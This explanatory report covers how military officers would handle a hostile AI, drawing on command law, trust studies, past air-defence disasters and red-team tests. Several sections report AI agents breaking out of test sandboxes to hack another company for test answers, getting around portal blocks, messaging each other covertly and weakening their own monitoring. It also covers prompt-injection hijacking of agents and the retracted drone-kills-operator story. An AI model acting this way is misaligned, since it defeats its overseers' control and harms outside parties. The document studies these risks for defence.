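# How Military Officers Would Respond to a Hostile AI: Command Authority and Decisions Under Attack

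## Military command and the threat from a hostile AI

Military command is the legal authority to give binding orders to an armed force, together with responsibility for the results. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work that supports this authority, including drafting staff papers, guarding networks, picking out possible targets and steering drones. A hostile AI is one whose actions threaten the force, whether an enemy runs it, an intruder has hijacked it, or it acts against its own operators' wishes. No armed force has publicly reported a full attack by a hostile AI, so any account of what officers would do must draw on law, doctrine, exercises, and incidents that partly resemble such an attack.

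### How an order reaches a ship

Suppose the president of the United States orders a destroyer in the Persian Gulf to escort a tanker through a strait. The president gives the order to the secretary of defense, who passes it to the four-star officer in charge of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. The order then goes to the admiral in charge of naval forces there, the commander of a group of ships, and finally the destroyer's captain, who tells the watch on the bridge to set a course. This line of people is the chain of command. Federal law fixes the top of it, from president to secretary to regional commander, unless the president directs otherwise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may transmit the order but has no authority to originate one. This distinction matters when someone has to decide whether a message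 on a screen is an order at all.

Command is the right to give orders, and it belongs to a person. Control is the work of finding out what is happening and making ships, aircraft and people act on a decision. Soldiers usually use the two words together, but the threat of a hostile AI is a reason to distinguish them. A captain whose radios fail still has command of the ship, while an intruder who feeds false instructions to the ship's drone controls it without having command.

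Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their theory is not specific to the military, but it fits the destroyer well. They divide control into a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On the ship, radar and lookouts do the sensing, the captain decides, and the helm, guns and drones carry out the intervention. An attacker can break the loop at any point, and a false radar picture may do as much harm as a jammed gun. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. They also distinguish levels of control. A captain who has lost a drone, for example, may still bring the tanker through.

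No captain can approve every action on board, so captains delegate, which means giving a subordinate or a machine permission in advance to act within set limits. A captain might allow the officer on watch to fire at any missile heading for the ship, or might switch a close-range gun to automatic because missiles arrive before people have time to talk. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, counts the Phalanx, an anti-missile gun that many navies already carry, among weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. A captain who delegates a task remains responsible for it. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, as Wood summarises it, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, that the weapons work within limits of time and place, and that operators have clear procedures for turning the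 weapons off.

### Enemy-run, hijacked and rogue AI

An enemy-run AI is a weapon or tool that an opponent controls. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Although the tool was American, the hostile party was the people directing it. Officers can treat an attack like this much like other enemy action. They can defend against it, establish who ordered it, and ask their superiors what the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when and how to use force) allow in reply. Threats and bargaining have some effect because a government can call the attack off.

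Attackers can hijack a military force's own AI and use it to harm that force. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that attackers could turn popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against their users by planting instructions in outside software that the users had asked the agents to check for dangers. A unit whose network defence agent has been hijacked this way urgently needs to isolate the agent, check everything it touched and restore a clean copy. Striking back at the intruder can wait, and may not help, because the opening that let the intruder in will still be there.

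No human directs the harm a rogue AI does. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that shared discoveries, divided up the work and took instructions from one another. One agent told the rest to hold while it prepared its next step, and others waited, which amounted to a small chain of command with no lawful authority. No government was behind the intrusion, so there was none to deter, and the people who could stop it worked for OpenAI, the company that had started it. They ended it by stopping the test runs and quarantining the model.

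Victims could not tell the difference from the attack itself. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it did not know which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not link its own agents to the break-in until 20 July. Australia waited far longer to be told of an incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that an OpenAI agent got around blocks on a public health-statistics portal on 18 June and that the company noticed in August. OpenAI wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, using a public mailbox that staff opened once a day. The company found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

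Four days and 84 days are both long times in a naval engagement. An officer under attack will probably have to act on a guess about what kind of AI is responsible, and that guess matters most when deciding whether to retaliate. Isolating an infected machine does little harm if the guess is wrong, but it would be a catastrophe to fire on a foreign state when the attack came from an American company's runaway test.

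### Where armed forces use AI in late 2026

The most widespread military AI does office work. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a platform with a version of Google's Gemini chatbot. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million workers were using the platform by then. By late September a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of ChatGPT on the platform, all of them unclassified.

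Routine military paperwork contains much that an enemy would like to know. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom. Someone gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected, and asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The system produces a list of weak points that no single document contained. An intruder inside the system could ask the same question. Units still have strong reasons to connect their data. For example, an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

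AI agents also work on the Army's own networks, where a mistake or a hijacking would do more direct damage. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build them. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the team trains agents in an isolated test area, and how people check and retrain them before they move to the live network. The task force has drawn up an entire cyber protection team made of agents. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that it treats each agent like a human operator with narrow permissions and loosens the limits as the agents learn. He said no agent had strayed yet.

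That is a commander's account of his own programme, and it covers only what his people have noticed. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. A clean record therefore depends on both how the agents behave and how well they are monitored, and an outsider cannot separate the two. Armed forces develop junior officers by loosening limits in step with good behaviour. It is less clear whether this suits software that can behave well for months and then be given a task it cannot solve.

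Targeting aids are closer to the use of force. They work mainly by comparing images and flagging changes or possible military objects for a person to check. Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* described this in 2023, along with the goal of linking sensors across all the services so that a ship could fire using radar data from another source. The article also pointed out that a little corrupted data could spread widely through such a connected system. The best-known American product is the Maven Smart System, which gathers sensor data on a shared map and helps staff find and assign targets. MeriTalk reported that by November 2026 a Pentagon task force was working inside military units to build AI tools on Maven and other platforms.

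In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned vessels, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). It also wants fewer people to direct them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a competition, worth up to $100 million, for software that would let one operator run a mixed fleet in plain language. The operator would state the effect, limits, timing and priorities and leave the rest to the machines. This is delegation as defined earlier, except that the operator depends on the software to interpret orders correctly. A human subordinate who finds an order ambiguous can ask what the captain meant, and usually knows the captain well enough to guess. A single compromised orchestrator could also misdirect every vehicle under it.

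### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a headquarters to unite the scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to buy equipment and shape careers that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. An interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare for the new command.

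The Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet operational. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, in which the team's leaders promised to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, which is a headquarters that directs forces in a region or for a function. Without legislation, the leaders wrote, the secretary could delegate the authorities he already has.

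Congress may well not support the new command. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar command into its version of the annual defence bill, but by December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in that bill as weak. Money is a second obstacle. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up funds were in a separate budget bill whose passage was in doubt. The White House budget director has since acknowledged that a large defence bill of that type is unlikely to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*. For now, an officer whose drones turned hostile would report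 up the existing chain of command, through the regional commander, and the new headquarters would have no say.

The Pentagon's oversight of AI has grown more slowly than its use of AI. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still unfinished. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports these findings along with a complaint from Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, that the department has plenty of principles but too little clarity about who is responsible for what. Bacon was talking about peacetime administration, but in a crisis the same lack of clarity would leave a captain unsure whom to call.

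Other armed forces are moving the same way, though they publish less about it. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in 2025. The British government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" in 2027 to connect sensors with weapons across the services. China's 2019 defence white paper said war was evolving towards "informationized" forms, which depend on data and networks, and that "intelligent warfare", in which AI plays a central part, was on the horizon. These are purchases and plans, and they provide no count of users or agents to compare with the American figures and little information about what a Chinese or British captain may delegate to a machine.

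### The drone that did not kill its operator

Much public discussion of rogue military AI goes back to a story that was wrong. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites, but a human operator could veto each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower used to send the vetoes.

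Newspapers around the world ran the story at the start of June. An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the Society added a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. The Society wrote that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", but he also called the result a plausible outcome.

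So the episode is evidence only of what one well-placed officer thought could happen. Wood, who accepts the correction, argues that a drone that behaved this way in a trial would fail its review, because testing is meant to find such faults. He worries more that public alarm will lead developers to hide their failures. Events in 2026 only partly support his argument. During testing, OpenAI agents did break through barriers in pursuit of a test score, which is the mechanism in Hamilton's tale without the violence. Wood expected people to catch such behaviour safely at that stage. The test did expose the fault, but only after the agents had broken into another company's servers.

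Wood's other example is a real event. In February 2007, the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line over the Pacific, disabling navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. The pilots managed to fly back. No attack or AI was involved, but a hostile AI could cause the same kind of problem deliberately.

### Evidence about a crisis that has not happened

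Several kinds of evidence bear on how officers would respond, and each is weak in its own way.

- Law and doctrine, including the revised US doctrine on targeting, show what an officer is supposed to do and who may order it, but not whether frightened people with failing screens will comply.
- Wargames and tabletop exercises, in which players take official roles and talk through a scripted crisis, show which options experienced people reach for and where they disagree. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has run one about a rogue AI. Players know that nobody will die.
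- Experiments can show that one factor, such as a machine's confident advice, changes what people decide, usually on a task much smaller than a battle.
- Security tests prove that a way into a system exists, which is different from proving that an enemy has found it or could use it in wartime.
- Accidents like the F-22 failure show how crews cope when equipment fails at random. An adversary would pick the moment.
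- Nuclear false alarms come closest to the real pressure, since the duty officers believed that the stakes were as high as stakes can be. There are few of them, and the known ones all ended without a launch, so they cannot show how often such luck holds.
- Recent incidents with rogue agents show what current AI does uninvited and how long people take to notice, though the victims so far have been companies and a statistics portal, with no one shooting at them.

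## How far officers trust machines under pressure

Officers can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine has the better record. A hijacked radar picture would do the most harm to a crew with automation bias, while a crew with algorithm aversion might switch off a reliable radar because some other system had failed.

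In experiments, people with military training mostly keep their own first judgement, but they defer to a machine more often when told it has passed thorough tests. Few of these experiments used serving officers, and none put participants in danger or involved a hostile machine. Fatal mistakes with air-defence systems in 1988 and 2003 provide some of the missing evidence.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

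Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a teammate suggested an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether the teammate had finished testing and training, and whether the suggestion was right.

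Participants changed their answers after 23% of suggestions. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for people who had got them all right.

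These figures count all changed answers, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the machine's suggestion is wrong. They therefore measure how readily people change their answers at a machine's suggestion, which is broader than automation bias. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft could settle the question. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages appear to include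 trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the comparison group had an 18.2% chance.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. The AI was right in about half the trials, so 44% of all trials is close to nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. In most of the trials counted as rejections, the cadet had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

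The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Trusting a well-tested adviser is sensible in peacetime, but it would help an intruder, because a hijacked system keeps the reputation it earned before the hijacking. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An attacker would therefore do best to hijack the system that a crew has had least reason to doubt.

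West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the comparison cannot prove it because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later. The task also did not test whether participants would notice an aircraft that the machine had failed to report, although a hostile AI could do great damage by leaving a real attacker off the screen.

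### Approving a weapon without trusting it

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed more senior officers there and at the Naval War College. Many future generals and admirals study at the two schools. Lushenko (2023) randomly divided the officers into five groups. One group read about a military AI with no detail about its role. The other four read about an AI used either on the battlefield or for strategy, under either human or machine oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the AI, and their support for using it, from one to five.

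Officers' trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group for an AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5% lower for one that helped with strategy under human oversight. Oddly, support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

Lushenko calls this a trust paradox, a term also used in research on the American public. PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* quotes Julie George, one of the researchers on that project, who lists possible reasons for it, including a fear of missing out, hope that later versions will be more trustworthy, and a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks. An officer could easily hold all three views about a drone swarm.

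The survey is evidence against the simple claim that officers trust machines too much, but it is not very reassuring. An officer who backs a weapon for fear that the enemy will have one first may later have to fight with it, and by then private doubts will not slow it down. Lushenko also states that the survey used a convenience sample, which cannot represent the whole US military.

A companion survey looked for the features that would earn officers' trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint design, in which each person rates several versions of something whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. Nearly a hundred war-college officers produced more than 800 ratings, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. On a scale from zero to one:

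- The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest.
- Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mixture of human and machine control.
- International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation.
- The largest number of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31 compared with almost none.

Fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, a little above the midpoint, so these officers were cautious about them but did not reject them. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. Another worried that China, if it had adopted the same technology, might also have found ways to compromise it. On average, though, trust did not depend on which other countries used the system.

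Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The scenarios also told officers in advance what results the AI would produce, including how many civilians it would kill and how many soldiers it would save, which officers in a real fight learn only afterwards.

Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 student officers at American universities in November 2023. Modern War Institute reports that they trusted the AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system, especially if it contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets were more cautious, but they were identifying aircraft, while the university students were rating imaginary weapons. The same young officer could welcome an error-prone weapon in general and still refuse its advice about a particular plane.

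There is less evidence from other armed forces. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers assessed military AI on largely similar grounds. The American answers all date from 2023, before most Pentagon staff had a chatbot at work, though some answers were published only in 2026.

### A crisis game near Taiwan

Games are somewhat closer to a crisis, because players must agree on orders. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. They mainly wanted to compare human players with language models, but the human games also tested how far people take a machine's reliability into account.

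In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The ships have a new AI defence system that has passed its tests but has never faced a crisis. It can choose targets and fire by itself, which makes the group 25–30% more effective in combat, or it can leave the firing to a person. The organisers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and told others 95–99%. They also varied the crew's training, from mostly computer-based lessons to practice under realistic stress. Each team then recommended rules of engagement to the president.

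Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising, because a system that misjudges 15 to 30 threats in every hundred is far less suitable for automatic fire than one that misjudges one to five. After the AI misfired and killed Chinese militiamen in the second half of the game, the teams' choices did depend on whether they heard that China seemed to want escalation or calm.

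The result is hard to reconcile with the conjoint survey, in which officers gave precision considerable weight. Perhaps people who care about accuracy when answering a questionnaire overlook it when managing a crisis. The game may also have been too small to detect a change, since only about a dozen of the 48 teams played each of its four versions, and Lamparth and colleagues give no effect size. Teams could also keep a person in charge of firing, which would make the machine's accuracy seem less urgent. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a separate set of crisis games in which the level of AI capability likewise had no observable effect on players' strategy.

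Participants in the Taiwan game played deputy cabinet officials and a regional commander, not a ship's operations crew. But officials at that level set the limits within which a crew works. If they ignored a system's error rate, the crew would face the consequences.

### The Vincennes misreads a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 approached. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed in a civilian air corridor. But the crew read the data as showing a fighter descending towards them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Based on those readings, the captain, Will Rogers, judged the aircraft a threat and ordered two missiles fired, which hit it nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

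The crew's mistake persisted after the fight. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found instead that the aircraft was climbing at between 400 and 475 miles an hour and had stayed inside the corridor.

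So the machine's data were right, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci's response suggests that the display made them easy to misread. He ordered changes to the screens that show approaching targets, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. He also wanted psychological tests for Aegis operators, so he may have doubted that they were adequately prepared. Time was also short, since an aircraft nine miles away at the speed Fogarty gave is little more than a minute from the ship.

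Fogarty put most weight on the crew's state of mind. He thought stress from the gunfight, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. In other words, people who expected an attack may have seen the figures an attack would produce. Carlucci and Crowe found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline. The memorandum at the front of Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew an administrative censure.

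Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They say Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Fogarty's findings fit better with the crew having misread the system. Training might persuade a crew to trust a machine more, but it would not have helped people who thought they were already following it.

### The Patriots that fired on friendly aircraft

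During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, a US Navy fighter, killing three people in all. Much more information is public about the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

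The first failure was in the aircraft's identification friend or foe system, which answers coded signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. The cockpit warning light failed too, so the two airmen did not know. Believing it was safe, they began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet and came within about 16 miles, or a minute's flying time, of a Patriot battery, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

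The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew had reason to think they were the target. They followed their self-defence rules and fired. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause of the shootdown, but that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). He pointed to the broad criteria that Patriot used to recognise such missiles. The rules of engagement were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft whose identification system had failed, according to The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*.

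The battery was in autonomous mode, which FlightGlobal (2004) linked to its communications equipment. "Autonomous" seems to mean that the battery was working alone, since its human operators fired the missile. A battery working alone has fewer people to ask whether a British jet is due home. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reproduces the inquiry's list of contributory factors, which also includes firing doctrine, crew training and airspace control, but not the display.

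Unlike Aegis in 1988, the Patriot system was wrong, and its operators believed it. Their mistake looks like automation bias, but they were also following procedure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation that wrote them. Horowitz and Kahn say much the same of both Patriot accidents, which they trace to an error in an automated aid and a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A more sceptical crew might have hesitated over the Tornado, but it would have had to go against its instructions with about a minute to decide.

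### Why attitudes do not predict conduct

The captain of the Vincennes acted on his crew's report of what the computer showed, which they had misread. His own opinion of computers had little effect on his decision, and a survey of captains would not have revealed the misreading. The Patriot crew's opinions mattered little because whoever wrote the classification criteria and the rules of engagement had already decided how much weight to give the machine's label. A commander's trust in a system probably matters most before a fight, when there is still time to decide how much to delegate to it.

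Surveys also ask about a type of system, whereas a crew in action has to decide whether one dot on a screen is an enemy. Someone who doubts machines in general may see no reason to doubt this one, and someone who likes them may still misread the screen. Both crews thought they were under attack and that waiting might kill them. Under that pressure, one crew believed a machine that was wrong, the other misread a machine that was right, and both gave the same order.

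These few disasters are a biased sample. Armed forces hold inquiries when civilians or allies die, but a crew that weighs a machine's output correctly usually attracts no attention, so these cases cannot show how often crews get it right.

A hostile AI could also cause officers to lose trust in their machines during a battle. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people's distrust grew after a system had failed, even when it was normally very reliable. Officers who discover that an intruder controls one of their systems may go from trusting every screen to doubting them all within minutes. Sometimes doubt is the right response, as it was for Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. But if a crew stops believing a working radar while real missiles are on their way, the attacker benefits again without having to break into another system.

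## Recognising a compromised system or a false report

An attack on a ship's computers may at first look like an ordinary fault, such as a frozen screen, a radio that drops out or a drone that drifts off course. Military computers fail often enough without being attacked, as those on the six F-22s did in 2007, so a sailor who sees a frozen screen will reasonably restart it and carry on.

Many attackers want their work to look like a fault, because a crew that suspects an intruder will start looking for one. A compromised system (one whose outputs or actions an attacker can alter) may also show no symptoms for months. Hijacked AI agents could be especially hard to spot. For example, an agent that defends a network has permission to change settings and close connections, so its sabotage could look like maintenance.

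### How testers broke into American weapons

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is still the fullest public account of what operators notice when their systems are attacked. It draws on reports of tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017, in which a team playing the attacker tried to break into weapon systems in the later stages of development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had weaknesses that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

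One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up passwords on the internet, because nobody had changed the software's default passwords. A Pentagon test official objected that such times mean little, since a determined enemy could work on a password for months or years. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but an enemy with that much time makes the findings more worrying.

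One team took over the operators' terminals so it could see what the operators saw and how they reacted when it disrupted the system. Another displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Few crews would mistake that message for a fault, but a real attacker would have no reason to announce the break-in.

The operators often missed much plainer signs:

- One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another went unnoticed although it was deliberately "noisy" and made no effort to hide.
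- A team rebooted a system to put it out of action for a short time. The operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.
- One system's intrusion detector, which is software that looks for suspicious activity, correctly picked up the testers. Its warning was always red, however, and the operators had stopped paying attention to it.
- Several systems recorded the testers' activity in their logs, but the operators did not read them. One system had no written procedure for doing so.

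These operators were not especially careless, since anyone who investigated every crash on such an unreliable system would have had no time for other work. The developers who tolerated the crashes, and whoever set the detector so that it always showed red, had made an attack indistinguishable from normal operation. Better detectors would have helped little, because the existing ones had sometimes worked.

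Knowing about an attack did not always help operators either. If they failed to detect the testers, the testers told them about the attack to see how they would respond. In one test, operators spotted the intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. A ship far from port with its communications down might not get that help.

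Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that real attackers do not have the testers' limits on time and money. One team had only 41 hours with the system it tested, and in most of the reports GAO read, the testers played attackers of low to moderate skill. The tests probably understated what a capable enemy could do, at least against the designs of that period.

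GAO also cautioned that each example came from a single system, and that developers may have fixed weaknesses before the weapons reached units. However, one programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the next test team used the others to take control. Some weapons fared better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access. The review therefore cannot show what share of today's weapons an intruder could control, but it found that trained operators can work for weeks without noticing an intruder.

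### Fewer weapons under independent review

The newest findings are mainly about how much testing the Pentagon does. The office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, has lost many of its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* examined the cuts, which were part of a reorganisation. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that the office's oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes to 173. Because of the staff cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive attack.

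A service may still test a programme of its own that leaves the list, so the drop of about a third does not mean that 92 weapons went untested. It also does not show that weapons are easier to break into than in 2018. But a captain may now receive a weapon with a weakness that nobody has written down. If the weapon then behaves oddly, the captain will have less information to judge whether the cause is a known defect or an intruder.

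In September 2026 Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence, warned that decades of delayed maintenance had left the networks that connect these weapons in "potential peril". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) quotes him calling the ways an adversary could use AI agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity". Old, badly maintained networks also develop more faults without being attacked, and an attacker can hide among those faults.

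Training to spot tampering is patchy in the Pentagon's offices. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* describes a review of 18 large business systems, published in September 2026. At seven of them, staff either did not know of any training in recognising fraud or tampering, or had not taken it in the previous two years. Three lacked an approved cybersecurity strategy, and five used AI tools to help with security. These systems handle administration, not weapons, so the figures don't show how well prepared a ship's operations room is. But commanders use supply and maintenance records in their planning, and a clerk might be the first person able to notice that someone has altered them.

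Monitoring software does much of the watching for intruders, but OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

### False positions at sea and in the air

Most ships and drones find their position from satellite signals, such as those from the Global Positioning System (GPS). Jamming drowns out the signals, which a navigator will usually notice. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver keeps showing a position, but the wrong one.

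*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017), by Jahshan Bhatti and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, describes a 2013 test aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. With permission, their team used counterfeit GPS signals to make the yacht appear to drift off its planned track. When the crew steered to correct the drift, they took the yacht off course while the chart showed it back on track. Bhatti and Humphreys argue that an attacker can disguise such a deception as the effect of slowly changing ocean currents. Navigators routinely correct for currents, so a competent crew following good practice would steer the ship off course themselves.

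Unlike that crew, drone operators can use the drone's camera to check its reported position. In *Human Augmentation of UAV Cyber-Attack Detection* (2018), Haibei Zhu and colleagues at Duke University tested whether people could do this. Participants supervised several simulated drones, some of which came under GPS attack. A hijacked drone appeared in the wrong place on the map, while its camera showed the ground actually below it. By comparing the two, participants could detect attacks that the map alone would have hidden.

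Comparing the video with the drone's reported position takes attention and requires ground with recognisable features. It doesn't help over open sea, where the camera shows only water, or if the intruder controls the video as well as the position data. The participants also knew that drones might be attacked, which gave them a large advantage over a tired operator on an uneventful patrol. If the Pentagon manages to have one person direct a mixed fleet, that person will have even less time to look through each camera.

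### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a ship has a detector that looks for signs of an intruder. The figures here are invented for illustration. Before any alarm, the chance that an intruder has compromised the ship is 1 in 1,000. The detector sounds 95% of the time when there is an intruder and 2% of the time when there is none.

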